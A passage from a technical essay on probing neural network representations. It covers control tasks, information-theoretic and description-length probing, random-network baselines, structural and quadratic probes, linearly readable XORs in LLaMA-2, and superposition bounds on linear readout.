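On the real tags, the untrained network comes within a point of the trained layers, so accuracy alone gives almost no reason to think that ELMo learned anything about parts of speech. The random tags separate the trained and untrained networks better. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is easier to read from the untrained network, and that probes on ELMo's second layer have to rely on something else. That inference is reasonable, but it means the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

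*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the study by that standard, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the mistaken assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a task with random labels. They can, because they contain the word, and the word determines the label.

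### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole idea of restraining the probe. They hold that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it. A probe's cross-entropy is its average surprise at the correct label, and it equals H(T | R) plus a penalty, never negative, for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. So

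I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

Every probe gives a lower bound on how much information the activations contain about the feature. Better probes give tighter bounds, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. A probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain that information, so the probe having "just learned the task" is not an alternative to the activations encoding the feature.

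The next step of the argument is more damaging to probing. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on a piece of data can add information about something else. A network computes its activations from the sentence S, so the activations can't be more informative about the label than the sentence is. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle also work backwards from the activations to the sentence, so they can't be less informative either:

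I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S), and so I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The assumption that each sentence has its own activation vector is mild, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. But under this assumption the equation holds for nearly any network, trained or not, so in this sense even the untrained Othello network contained the full board state.

This means that every feature one can compute from the input is present in the activations as a whole. The third step of the argument, from a failed linear probe to an absent feature, would therefore always be false. Anyone who says that a network lacks such a feature has to mean that the feature is hard to extract, and has to explain what "hard" means. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction is worth studying, but they object that researchers had not defined it, and that counting a probe's layers is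 not a definition.

They also object that the random tags in a control task depend only on the word, whereas real words can be ambiguous, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. They add that a lookup table is the ideal way to solve a control task, so probes that are bad at memorizing score better on selectivity, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. The first objection seems weak, because a control task doesn't have to resemble language to show that a probe can memorize. The second is stronger, because measuring selectivity doesn't justify counting a memorized answer for less.

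Their own experiments show the limits of the information-theoretic view in practice. They compared BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to training the probes on limited data. So even the best available probe partly measures how easy the information is to extract. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

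### Putting a price on extraction

One answer had appeared a month earlier. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort behind a probe's accuracy as well as the accuracy itself. They imagine that Alice has the activations x and the labels y, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe p, the message would cost

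−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, which is the probe's total cross-entropy. But Bob has no probe, so Alice has to pay for that too. There are two ways to count the cost.

In the online code, Alice and Bob agree on a probe design and a training procedure. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train a probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If pⱼ is the probe after j blocks,

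online length = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ pⱼ(labels in block j + 1 | their activations)

A probe that needs many examples makes the message longer because its early predictions are poor.

The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a probability distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β:

variational length = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

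The first term measures how far β has moved from α. Weights that don't need precise values cost little to send.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks. On ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the variational code needed 267 kilobits to send the random tags and only 163 to send the real ones. On the first contextual layer the gap was much wider, with 470 kilobits for the random tags and 85 for the real ones. Without any model, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits. The variational method also removes hidden units that a probe doesn't need. On the first contextual layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. It is fair to define "easy to extract" as having regularity that a small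 probe can exploit, and the two codes largely agree.

Random networks do less well by code length than by accuracy, but still surprisingly well, so a short code is evidence of learning only when compared with a random network's code. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the input layer with random matrices. In a second tagging dataset, encoding the labels took 483 kilobits from the input layer, 209 from the first trained layer and 273 from the random one. The random layer achieved about three quarters of the trained layer's reduction, presumably because it mixes neighbouring words into each vector without destroying much. On one task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one, though the online code was not.

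Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. They first fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve when predicting Y from X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor sees nothing. Usable information is the difference:

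I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information in the ordinary sense as the plain text. A reader who can't break the code can use almost none of that information until somebody decrypts the message.

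The two-neuron layer from the beginning works the same way. If the four kinds of text are equally common, the layer holds 0 bits of usable information about "exactly one of cat and happy" for linear classifiers and 1 bit for small neural networks. If the next layer computes the XOR and stores it as a direction, the figure for linear classifiers also rises to 1 bit. This answers the 2020 theorem, because by this measure a network can make a feature usable. It also means that a failed linear probe shows only that the layer holds little information about the feature that linear classifiers can use.

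### A random network that passes the linear test

Even a linear probe can succeed on its own. Kutluozen and colleagues showed this in a simulation where they knew the features exactly. Each input depends on two numbers, z₁ and z₂, drawn uniformly from a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turns the two numbers into an input x, and a small neural network turns x into activations f(x). They tested whether a linear probe could recover z₁ and z₂ from f(x).

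The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of variation that it predicts. It is also, apart from a scale factor, the usable information for a family of linear predictors in Xu and colleagues' theory. Kutluozen and colleagues compute it in both directions, with the best linear prediction in each case:

forward R² = 1 − (average squared error in predicting z from f(x)) / (variance of z)

reverse R² = 1 − (average squared error in predicting f(x) from z) / (variance of f(x))

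Forward and reverse R² can differ, as in a made-up layer with five neurons of equal variance. The first neuron equals a feature z, and the other four are uncorrelated with it. A probe that reads only the first neuron predicts z perfectly, so forward R² is 1. But z explains only the first neuron's variance, which is a fifth of the layer's total, so reverse R² is 0.2.

The simulation gave almost the same figures for a network with random weights. Its forward R² approached 1 at a width of about 100 neurons, while its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. The forward result follows from a known theorem about random features. With enough random non-linear functions of the input, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth target. The rest of the variance consists mostly of other functions of the same two numbers, not noise. These functions bend the flat square of possible values into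 a curved surface.

Networks trained to output z also had a forward R² of 1, but their reverse R² varied. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without one. Reverse R² therefore depends on how a network was trained as well as on whether it has learned the features.

The paper proposes three tests to go with probe accuracy:

- **Reverse predictivity** is reverse R², compared with the highest value it could take. For r independent features, that ceiling is the share of variance along the r directions in which the activations vary most.
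- **Spectral concentration** takes those same r directions, gives them equal weight and asks how much of the variation along them is linear in the features.
- **Out-of-distribution generalization** trains the probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different drawing style.

Kutluozen and colleagues applied all three to DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, using cartoon scenes with four people and two animals whose positions they controlled. A linear probe recovered the positions from one of the model's summary vectors with a forward R² of 0.88. With random weights the figure was 0.33, or 0.66 after the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights. So at a realistic width of 768 dimensions, random features aren't enough for a linear probe to recover the positions fully. Reverse R² separated the models more clearly, at 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for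 the random one. The researchers computed the ceiling for one of the two drawing styles, where the trained model reached 35% of it and the random model 5%. Probes trained on one drawing style lost accuracy on the other in both models, but they transferred better in the trained model.

A low reverse R² rules out only a linear world model in the paper's strict sense, which the linear representation hypothesis doesn't require. A language model with thousands of features could store "cat" linearly, along a direction that carries a tiny part of the variance, and still score low. Kutluozen and colleagues note that features on sparse or overlapping directions also score low, as does a feature that the network stores along a curve. Larger versions of DINOv3 gave better position decoding but a lower reverse R². For features that were never likely to account for much of the variance, the comparison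 with a random network of the same design is probably more useful.

### Choosing the family on principle

If every conclusion depends on the family of probes, researchers need a reason to prefer one family. One approach is to guess the form of the code and restrict the probe to that form. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) does this for a sentence's grammatical tree, which links each word to the words that depend on it. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "was" is one link from "chef" and four from "store", although it comes right after "store" in the text.

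The structural probe learns a single matrix B and predicts the tree distance between words i and j from their vectors hᵢ and hⱼ:

predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

To rebuild the tree, one connects all the words using the links with the smallest total predicted distance. Squared distance suits trees well. Suppose each link has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and each word's vector is the sum of the links between it and the root. The difference between two words' vectors then contains exactly the links on the path between them, each with a plus or minus sign, so by Pythagoras its squared length is the number of those links. The path from "store" to "was" has three links up to "chef" and one more to "was", so the squared distance is 3 + 1 = 4.

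Hewitt and Manning found a suitable matrix for both ELMo and BERT, but not for their baselines. The probe's output is a sum of products of activations, so it is not a linear probe in the usual sense, but it is still too rigid to learn grammar from arbitrary vectors. In an accompanying post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), Hewitt adds that a probe can establish only whether a model encodes syntax in a form that the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax.

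*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that the rigid form's squared distances also capture the presence of a grammatical link better than its type and direction. Researchers still use structural probes on current models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits a separate one at each point of the residual stream and counts how many links of each grammatical type it recovers.

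Another approach is to give the probe the same form as the part of the network that reads the activations. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) took Xu and colleagues' definition and let V be everything that one attention head could compute. They trained a probe of this form from scratch to predict a sentence's syntactic tree. They estimate that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average, of which the probe extracted up to 28.0 from BERT. A symmetric version, closer to the structural probe, extracted only 23, and activations from an untrained model gave much less. But none of BERT's actual attention heads produced a pattern that closely resembled the tree. A probe built this way can show what information a component could use, but not whether the component uses it.

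By this principle, a linear probe is the right test for the final readout, which is linear, and a small non-linear probe is the right test for an MLP.

The most abstract proposal is based on symmetry. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, if two networks give the same output scores on every input, their final-layer activations are related by an invertible affine map, h → Ah + b, which can rotate, stretch, shear and shift the space. A property that the two networks share should not depend on which coordinates a researcher probes. So if a family of probes contains one that works for one network, it should contain an equivalent probe for the other.

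They also require the family to be a linear space of finite dimension, which keeps the probes simple. Every probe in it is then a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. The only continuous families that meet both requirements, apart from the trivial one, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations, which is enough to compute XOR. The structural probe is also quadratic. In a test with two features hidden in 64 dimensions, a linear probe predicted whether the features agreed with 50.1% accuracy, about chance, while a quadratic probe reached 100%.

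An unrestricted quadratic probe on a layer with 4,096 dimensions needs about 8.4 million coefficients, so Lee and Kondor prefer a restricted form whose main term is the product of two linear scores. They tested it on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using the outputs of simple linear probes on the two words as input. On the largest of three small language models, the restricted form had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.872 for an unrestricted quadratic probe, which overfitted, and 0.755 for a linear probe.

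The theorem gives a reason to try quadratic probes after a linear one fails, but not to avoid small neural networks. The family of ReLU probes with a fixed number of hidden units also stays the same under any affine change of coordinates, because the first layer's weights can absorb the change. The theorem excludes this family only because the sum of two such probes may need twice as many units, so the family is not a linear space. The symmetry argument also applies only to the final layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the middle layers, where most probing takes place, may have different symmetries and allow richer families of probes.

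## LLaMA-2 and the XOR of unrelated features

If a layer stores two features and nothing else about them, only a non-linear probe, such as Lee and Kondor's quadratic one, can read their XOR. If a linear probe can read the XOR, that would therefore be evidence that the network had computed it. In 2024, interpretability researcher Sam Marks found that linear probes on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B could read XORs with no evident use to the model.

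Marks had expected the opposite. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reported that probes trained without labels tend to pick up whatever feature is most prominent. Marks doubted that some of its results were possible. Rohin Shah, who worked on the paper, replied that if a language model stores two features as directions, their XOR may well be linearly readable too, even where the model has no obvious use for it. Shah claimed this only for the paper's setting, though he guessed that it was common. Marks ran the experiment to prove him wrong.

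### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Marks used about 1,500 statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and an equal number of negated ones. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then has three yes-or-no features: whether it begins with "Alice", whether it contains "not" and whether it is true.

Marks recorded the residual stream at layer 14, at the full stop that ends each text. He trained linear probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%. The probes for XORs were perfect or nearly perfect. The most surprising success was the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which is true of Alice's affirmative statements and Bob's negated ones, because it is hard to think of a continuation that depends on it. He got the same result when he moved the name to the end, and when he used random text followed by "true" or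 "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Only the accuracy on held-out texts matters here. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) discusses Cover's theorem, which implies that with enough dimensions a linear boundary can produce almost any labelling of a set of points. Marks had about 2,400 training texts in 5,120 dimensions, so a probe could have fitted even random labels to them, but it could not have predicted random labels for the other 600 texts better than chance.

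For a probe trained on the XOR, 75% is also a better baseline than chance. A probe that detects "at least one of Alice and not" gives the right answer for three of the four combinations, so it scores 75% even if the activations don't represent the XOR at all.

Marks's centring test removes this shortcut. He subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the affirmative ones. The two groups then have the same mean, and a linear probe can no longer tell them apart. If the layer held only one direction for "Alice" and one for "not", centring would leave only the "Alice" direction, which predicts the XOR no better than chance. Yet linear probes could still predict the XOR of "Alice" and "not", and the XOR of "not" and truth.

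XOR probes were less accurate on other models. One researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon reviews and probed an internal model for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Separate probes for the name and the sentiment were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and peaked at about 75%. If sentiment is readable with 90% accuracy, the "at least one" shortcut gives about 70%, so there was little sign of an XOR. The researcher had low confidence in the result. Others probed checkpoints from the training of Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, and XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only at the last layer of one checkpoint.

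### How small a trace is enough

If a and b are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

A linear probe can compute the first two terms because they form a weighted sum. The product ab is 1 only when both features are present. A threshold on a + b can detect that case, but the subtraction in the formula requires the value of ab, and no weighted sum of a and b equals ab.

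The four combinations are the corners of a square and, as with "cat" and "happy", no straight line separates the two corners where the XOR is true from the two where it is false. Of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs, only XOR and its negation have this problem. But if the "both" corner is even slightly outside the plane of the other three, a tilted plane can separate the true corners from the false ones.

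Suppose that u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activations are

h = a·u + b·v + ε·ab·w

where ε is the size of the trace that "both" leaves along the third direction. The probe

r = u + v − (2/ε)·w

gives the score r·h = a + b − 2ab, which is exactly the XOR. As the trace shrinks, the probe's weight on w grows, and the probe amplifies any noise in that direction by the same factor. The table assumes noise along w with a standard deviation of 0.01.

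| Size of the trace, ε | Weight on w | Noise in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | −20 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | −200 | 2 |

The score has to distinguish 0 from 1, so a trace of 0.1 is enough for about 99% accuracy, while a trace of 0.01 is useless. Accuracy depends on the size of the trace relative to the noise. In practice it also depends on the size of the weights, because researchers usually penalize large weights when training a probe, and the probe may then fail to use a faint trace.

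The network doesn't need a separate feature for "both". The terms with a in them can be rewritten as

a·u + ε·ab·w = a·(u + ε·b·w)

so a trace of "both" is the same thing as a direction for a that turns slightly when b is present. Any consistent dependence of this kind makes the XOR readable.

A layer can make only a limited number of XORs linearly readable. N features have about 2ᴺ XORs if one counts combinations of three or more, and far fewer if one counts only pairs. A theorem by Forster implies that if all combinations of the features can occur, error-free linear probes for every XOR need at least 2^(N/2) dimensions. With 5,120 dimensions, that is possible for at most 24 features. A language model surely tracks more than 24, so the claim that it makes every XOR linearly readable can't be true in its most general form.

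### Where the trace could come from

The simplest explanation is that every layer applies non-linear functions to mixtures of features, and some direction in the result separates the XOR by chance. To test this, Marks shuffled the entries within each of LLaMA's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since even a shuffled model gives the same word the same vector each time, but they did no better than the 75% baseline on the XOR.

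This is good evidence against pure chance as the explanation in LLaMA, but random layers can make XORs readable in other conditions. In a small simulation, another researcher passed random inputs through ten untrained MLPs with residual connections. Linear probes could read XORs when the input held many copies of each feature, but not when it held only one. Trained transformers often store features redundantly, though perhaps not to that degree.

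Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, gives a more detailed account of how XORs can arise as a by-product. He trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 100 yes-or-no inputs, of which three were on at a time, to make the AND of every pair linearly readable. In the solution the network learned, each neuron gives every input either a small positive weight or a larger negative one, apparently at random. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and an offset of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, the groups respond as follows:

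| a | b | Both weights positive | Only a's positive | Only b's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so any function of a and b is a weighted sum of the columns. For AND, one adds the first and last columns, subtracts the middle two and multiplies by 4. For XOR, one adds the middle two, subtracts twice the last and multiplies by 20/3. A network that needs only ANDs therefore also makes XORs readable. The XOR readout needs weights about 2.4 times as large overall as the readout of a single input, so a probe penalized for large weights will tend to use the single input.

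Newgas got a similar pattern after freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout. This seems to conflict with the result from Marks's shuffled model, but the two settings are very different. In the toy network, both inputs reach every neuron directly, with little other processing. In a shuffled LLaMA, information about "Alice" and "not" has to reach the full stop through attention heads that no longer retrieve anything in particular, and 14 layers of scrambled processing add noise. The shuffled model may contain a trace of the XOR that is too faint for a probe to find.

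Other explanations depend on what LLaMA has learned, so the shuffling test doesn't count against them. One is that features interfere with each other. An attention head's weights on earlier tokens add up to 1, so a head that fetches both "Alice" and "not" gives each less weight when both are present. The contribution of "Alice" then depends slightly on whether "not" is present, which is the turning direction described above. Marks favored a related explanation, that the model has learned many features that each correlate slightly with "both" and that a probe can add them up. He was not fully satisfied with it, because near-perfect accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few very reliable ones.

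The XORs might also be useful. Shah pointed out that a model may have to combine other features with "not" to capture the effect of a negation. This is plausible for the XOR of "not" and truth, since a negated statement is true exactly when the original is false, but negation doesn't explain the XOR of "true" and "banana". A broader version of the idea is that early layers compute many combinations in advance because any of them might be useful in later layers. If so, the useless XORs should disappear from networks trained under pressure to be sparse, which is worth testing.

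Shah and Marks both suspected that XORs are less salient than the features they combine, meaning that the activations vary less along the XOR directions. Marks's data fit this. He looked at the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The feature "not" lay along the first and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. One would expect a by-product to have low salience. Together with the failure of the shuffled model, this makes a side effect of learned computation the most likely explanation, although the experiments don't establish which side effect it is.

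### Readable features that are not basic

The first consequence is that a successful linear probe doesn't show that a feature is basic, meaning that the network computes it and uses it in its own right. Probing researchers already worried that a probe for truth might rely on single words, for instance if true statements in its training data mention China more often than false ones do. If a probe can also read XORs of words, it can rely on more complicated shortcuts. Suppose a model reads a film review followed by a claim that the review is positive or negative. The claim is usually correct if the review contains "great" and the claim says "positive", or if neither word appears. A linear probe could therefore use the XOR of the two words to predict whether the claim is correct, even in a model that doesn't understand the question.

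Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use Marks's finding to explain a failure of Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that looks for truth without labels. CCS takes two versions of a text, one ending in "positive" and one in "negative", and looks for a direction along which they differ consistently. If researchers add "banana" to both versions of some texts and "shed" to both versions of the others, the added word should cancel out when one version is subtracted from the other. But the XOR of "positive" and "banana" differs between the two versions, and the sign of that difference depends on which word was added, so CCS may find the added word instead of the truth.

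On Mistral-7B, which is about half the size of Marks's model, CCS was 53% accurate when the texts contained such words, while a probe trained with labels was 94% accurate. Laurito and colleagues then sorted the texts into clusters with similar activations and normalized each cluster separately, which should remove both the word's effect on the activations and the XOR term. CCS's accuracy rose to 77%. The improvement fits their explanation, but other interactions between the added word and the answer would also produce it.

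### A feature that never changes in training

The second consequence is that probes can fail. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on data in which b is always absent. On those data, a and a XOR b have the same value, so training favors neither feature's direction and the probe learns a mixture of both.

The calculation is easier if a and b are +1 when present and −1 when absent. Let x be +1 if exactly one of them is present and −1 otherwise, which makes x = −ab. The activations are

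h = a·u + b·v + s·x·w

where s is the salience of the XOR relative to a. In training b is −1, so x = a and

h = a·(u + s·w) − v

The two classes differ along u + s·w, which is the direction a standard probe will learn if the noise is the same in all directions. Its score on the training data is a·(1 + s²). On new data where b is +1, x is −a, and the score becomes

(u + s·w)·(a·u + v − s·a·w) = a·(1 − s²)

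| Salience of the XOR, s | Score in training | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a |
| 0.5 | 1.25a | 0.75a |
| 1 | 2a | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.25a | −1.25a |

If a and the XOR are equally salient, the probe does no better than chance on the new data, and if the XOR is more salient, the probe gets every answer wrong. But a has its own direction u, and a probe along u would have worked on both datasets. A researcher who saw only the failure might conclude that the network has no general representation of a. Varying b in training would fix this, but nobody can vary every feature that a language model represents.

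Linear probes often transfer in practice, which is further evidence that XORs are less salient. Marks's probe for truth worked on Bob's statements after training on Alice's, though it transferred less well from affirmative statements to negated ones. In a larger test, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. They then trained linear probes for the correct answer on Alice's prompts only. On Bob's prompts, the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. The probes transferred best in the middle layers and less predictably in later ones.

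Neuroscientists have studied the same geometry in animals. They call it mixed selectivity when neurons respond to combinations of task variables, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that non-linear mixing adds dimensions and so helps linear classifiers. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) test for this mixing by training a decoder under some conditions and testing it under others, for example training it to read shape from red objects and testing it on blue ones. Their two monkeys had to follow a "stay" or "shift" rule given by a picture. While the picture was visible, a linear decoder could read the rule from one monkey's prefrontal cortex, but decoders trained under some conditions did no better than chance under others.

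This test can also help tell basic features from derived ones. If s is below 1, a probe for a keeps the right sign when b changes, but a probe trained on the XOR learns the same mixture and falls below chance. Which variable passes the test depends on what the network or the brain has learned to emphasize. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques as they learned that a reward depended on the XOR of a colour and a shape. Early in learning, linear decoders could read colour, shape and XOR. Later, colour and shape became harder to read, but the XOR did not. In a simulated population that responded strongly only to the XOR, the XOR decoder transferred to new conditions, while the colour and shape decoders fell below chance.

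### Why Othello-GPT is different

In Othello-GPT, linear probes could barely read a disc's colour, which is the XOR of its owner and whose turn it is. So trained networks don't make every XOR of two readable variables linearly readable, and researchers have to check each case.

The difference may come from the symmetry of the game, which lets a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" do the same computation on every turn. That computation doesn't require the direction for "mine" to depend on whether black or white is playing, and without that dependence there is no trace of "both" to amplify. In LLaMA, no similar symmetry keeps the direction for "Alice" from depending on "not". The size of the task may also matter, since a faint trace for one disc would have to stand out against all the other discs in a residual stream of 512 dimensions.

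Researchers could test the first explanation by probing Othello-GPT for a different XOR, "exactly one of these two discs is mine". The network has to combine neighbouring discs to find legal moves, so under the interference account, linear probes should beat the 75% baseline for neighbouring squares. If they also beat it for distant squares that rarely matter to the same move, usefulness would be a poor explanation.

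## More features than dimensions, stored linearly but not linearly readable

Linear probes could read features from LLaMA-2 that the network has no evident use for. A network can also store a feature along a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, in a layer where no linear probe can read it. The second step of the argument about failed probes assumes instead that a linear probe will find any feature that is a direction.

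### Three features on one line

Suppose that a layer has a single neuron and stores three yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

x = f₁ + 2f₂ + 4f₃

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every combination gives a different activation, so x determines all three features. Each feature is also a direction in Elhage and colleagues' sense, because its presence adds a fixed vector to the activations, here a vector with one entry. Adding 2 to x when f₂ is absent gives exactly the activation for the same input with f₂ present.

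In one dimension, a linear probe can only compare x with a threshold. A threshold of 3.5 reads f₃ perfectly. For f₂, the best threshold is right in six of the eight cases. For example, counting f₂ as present whenever x is at least 2 is wrong for 4 and 5. For f₁, the best threshold is right in only five. A non-linear decoder can read all three features. It checks whether x is at least 4 and, if so, subtracts 4. It then does the same with 2, and what remains is f₁.

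One could also say that the layer stores a number from 0 to 7, and that the features are just its binary digits. Lee and colleagues' definition supports this description, because it counts a feature as linearly represented only if an accurate linear probe exists. That makes the second step of the argument true by definition, but a network that uses f₁ is then a counterexample to the first. Garg and colleagues define linear representation by how the layer stores the feature, which makes the first step true and the second false. On either definition, the failed probe doesn't show that f₁ is missing.

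The example requires high precision, since noise of half a unit in x would wipe out f₁. Real networks more plausibly have room for extra features because most features are absent most of the time.

### Overlap and sparsity

A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more than d features by using directions that overlap slightly. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with d.

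The cost is interference. If a layer stores feature j along the direction aⱼ with strength zⱼ, a probe bᵢ for feature i gives the score

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), with the sum over all other features j

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Absent features add nothing to the sum, so the amount of interference depends on how many features are present at once. Researchers call features sparse if only a few are present in any one input. This seems likely for language, because a sentence touches on very few of the topics a model represents.

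*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a very small example in which one neuron stores two yes-or-no features as h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. The ReLU explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features become rarer, while the best linear regression never explains more than half.

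A linear classifier can detect f₁ here even though linear regression predicts it poorly. The regression does poorly because its prediction for f₁ has to be lower at h = −1 than at h = 0, although f₁ is absent in both cases. The classifier needs only a threshold. If it counts f₁ as present when h is above 0.5, it is wrong only when both features are present, which is 1% of the time for p = 0.1. What a failed linear probe shows therefore depends on whether it was a regressor or a classifier.

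Non-linear decoders have limits too. If a plane holds three feature directions at 120° to each other, ReLUs can read any one feature perfectly when it is present alone. But when all three are present at equal strength, their vectors add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that from an input with no features.

### How many dimensions each decoder needs

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features as directions if at most k of them are present at once. With the best non-linear decoder, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a 2006 result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder chooses the combination of feature strengths that would produce the observed activations with the smallest sum of absolute values.

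For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that about k²·log m dimensions are enough and at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. The table compares the non-linear formula with this lower bound for a million features. Both omit constant factors, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

| Features present at once | Dimensions, non-linear decoder | Dimensions, linear probes |
|---|---|---|
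| 10 | 115 | 500 |
| 30 | 310 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 |

The last row is an example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which points out that a typical transformer width of 4,096 lies between the two figures.

The required dimension d grows with the square of k, the number of features present, because their interference adds up. The total stays below an error ε if each overlap is below ε/k. Random directions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be at least about k²/ε², multiplied by a logarithmic factor to cover every pair of features.

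The lower bound holds for every arrangement of the features. If d is too small, at least one probe must respond noticeably to 2k or more of the other features, and at least k of those responses have the same sign. An input that contains exactly k of the features with same-sign responses then makes the probe's error larger than allowed.

Even so, linear probes can read a very large number of features, and for a fixed k this number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Linear reading requires many dimensions mainly when many features are present together.

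Garg and colleagues also construct codes in which each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to the direction that stores it, while the storage directions of all the features nearly coincide. They do this by adding one long vector to every storage direction and a different long vector to every probe. Linear reading still works because, as with "cat" and "happy", each probe only needs a dot product near zero with the other features' storage directions. The effect disappears if the storage and probe vectors all have length 1 and the readings are nearly exact.

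### Worst cases and typical cases

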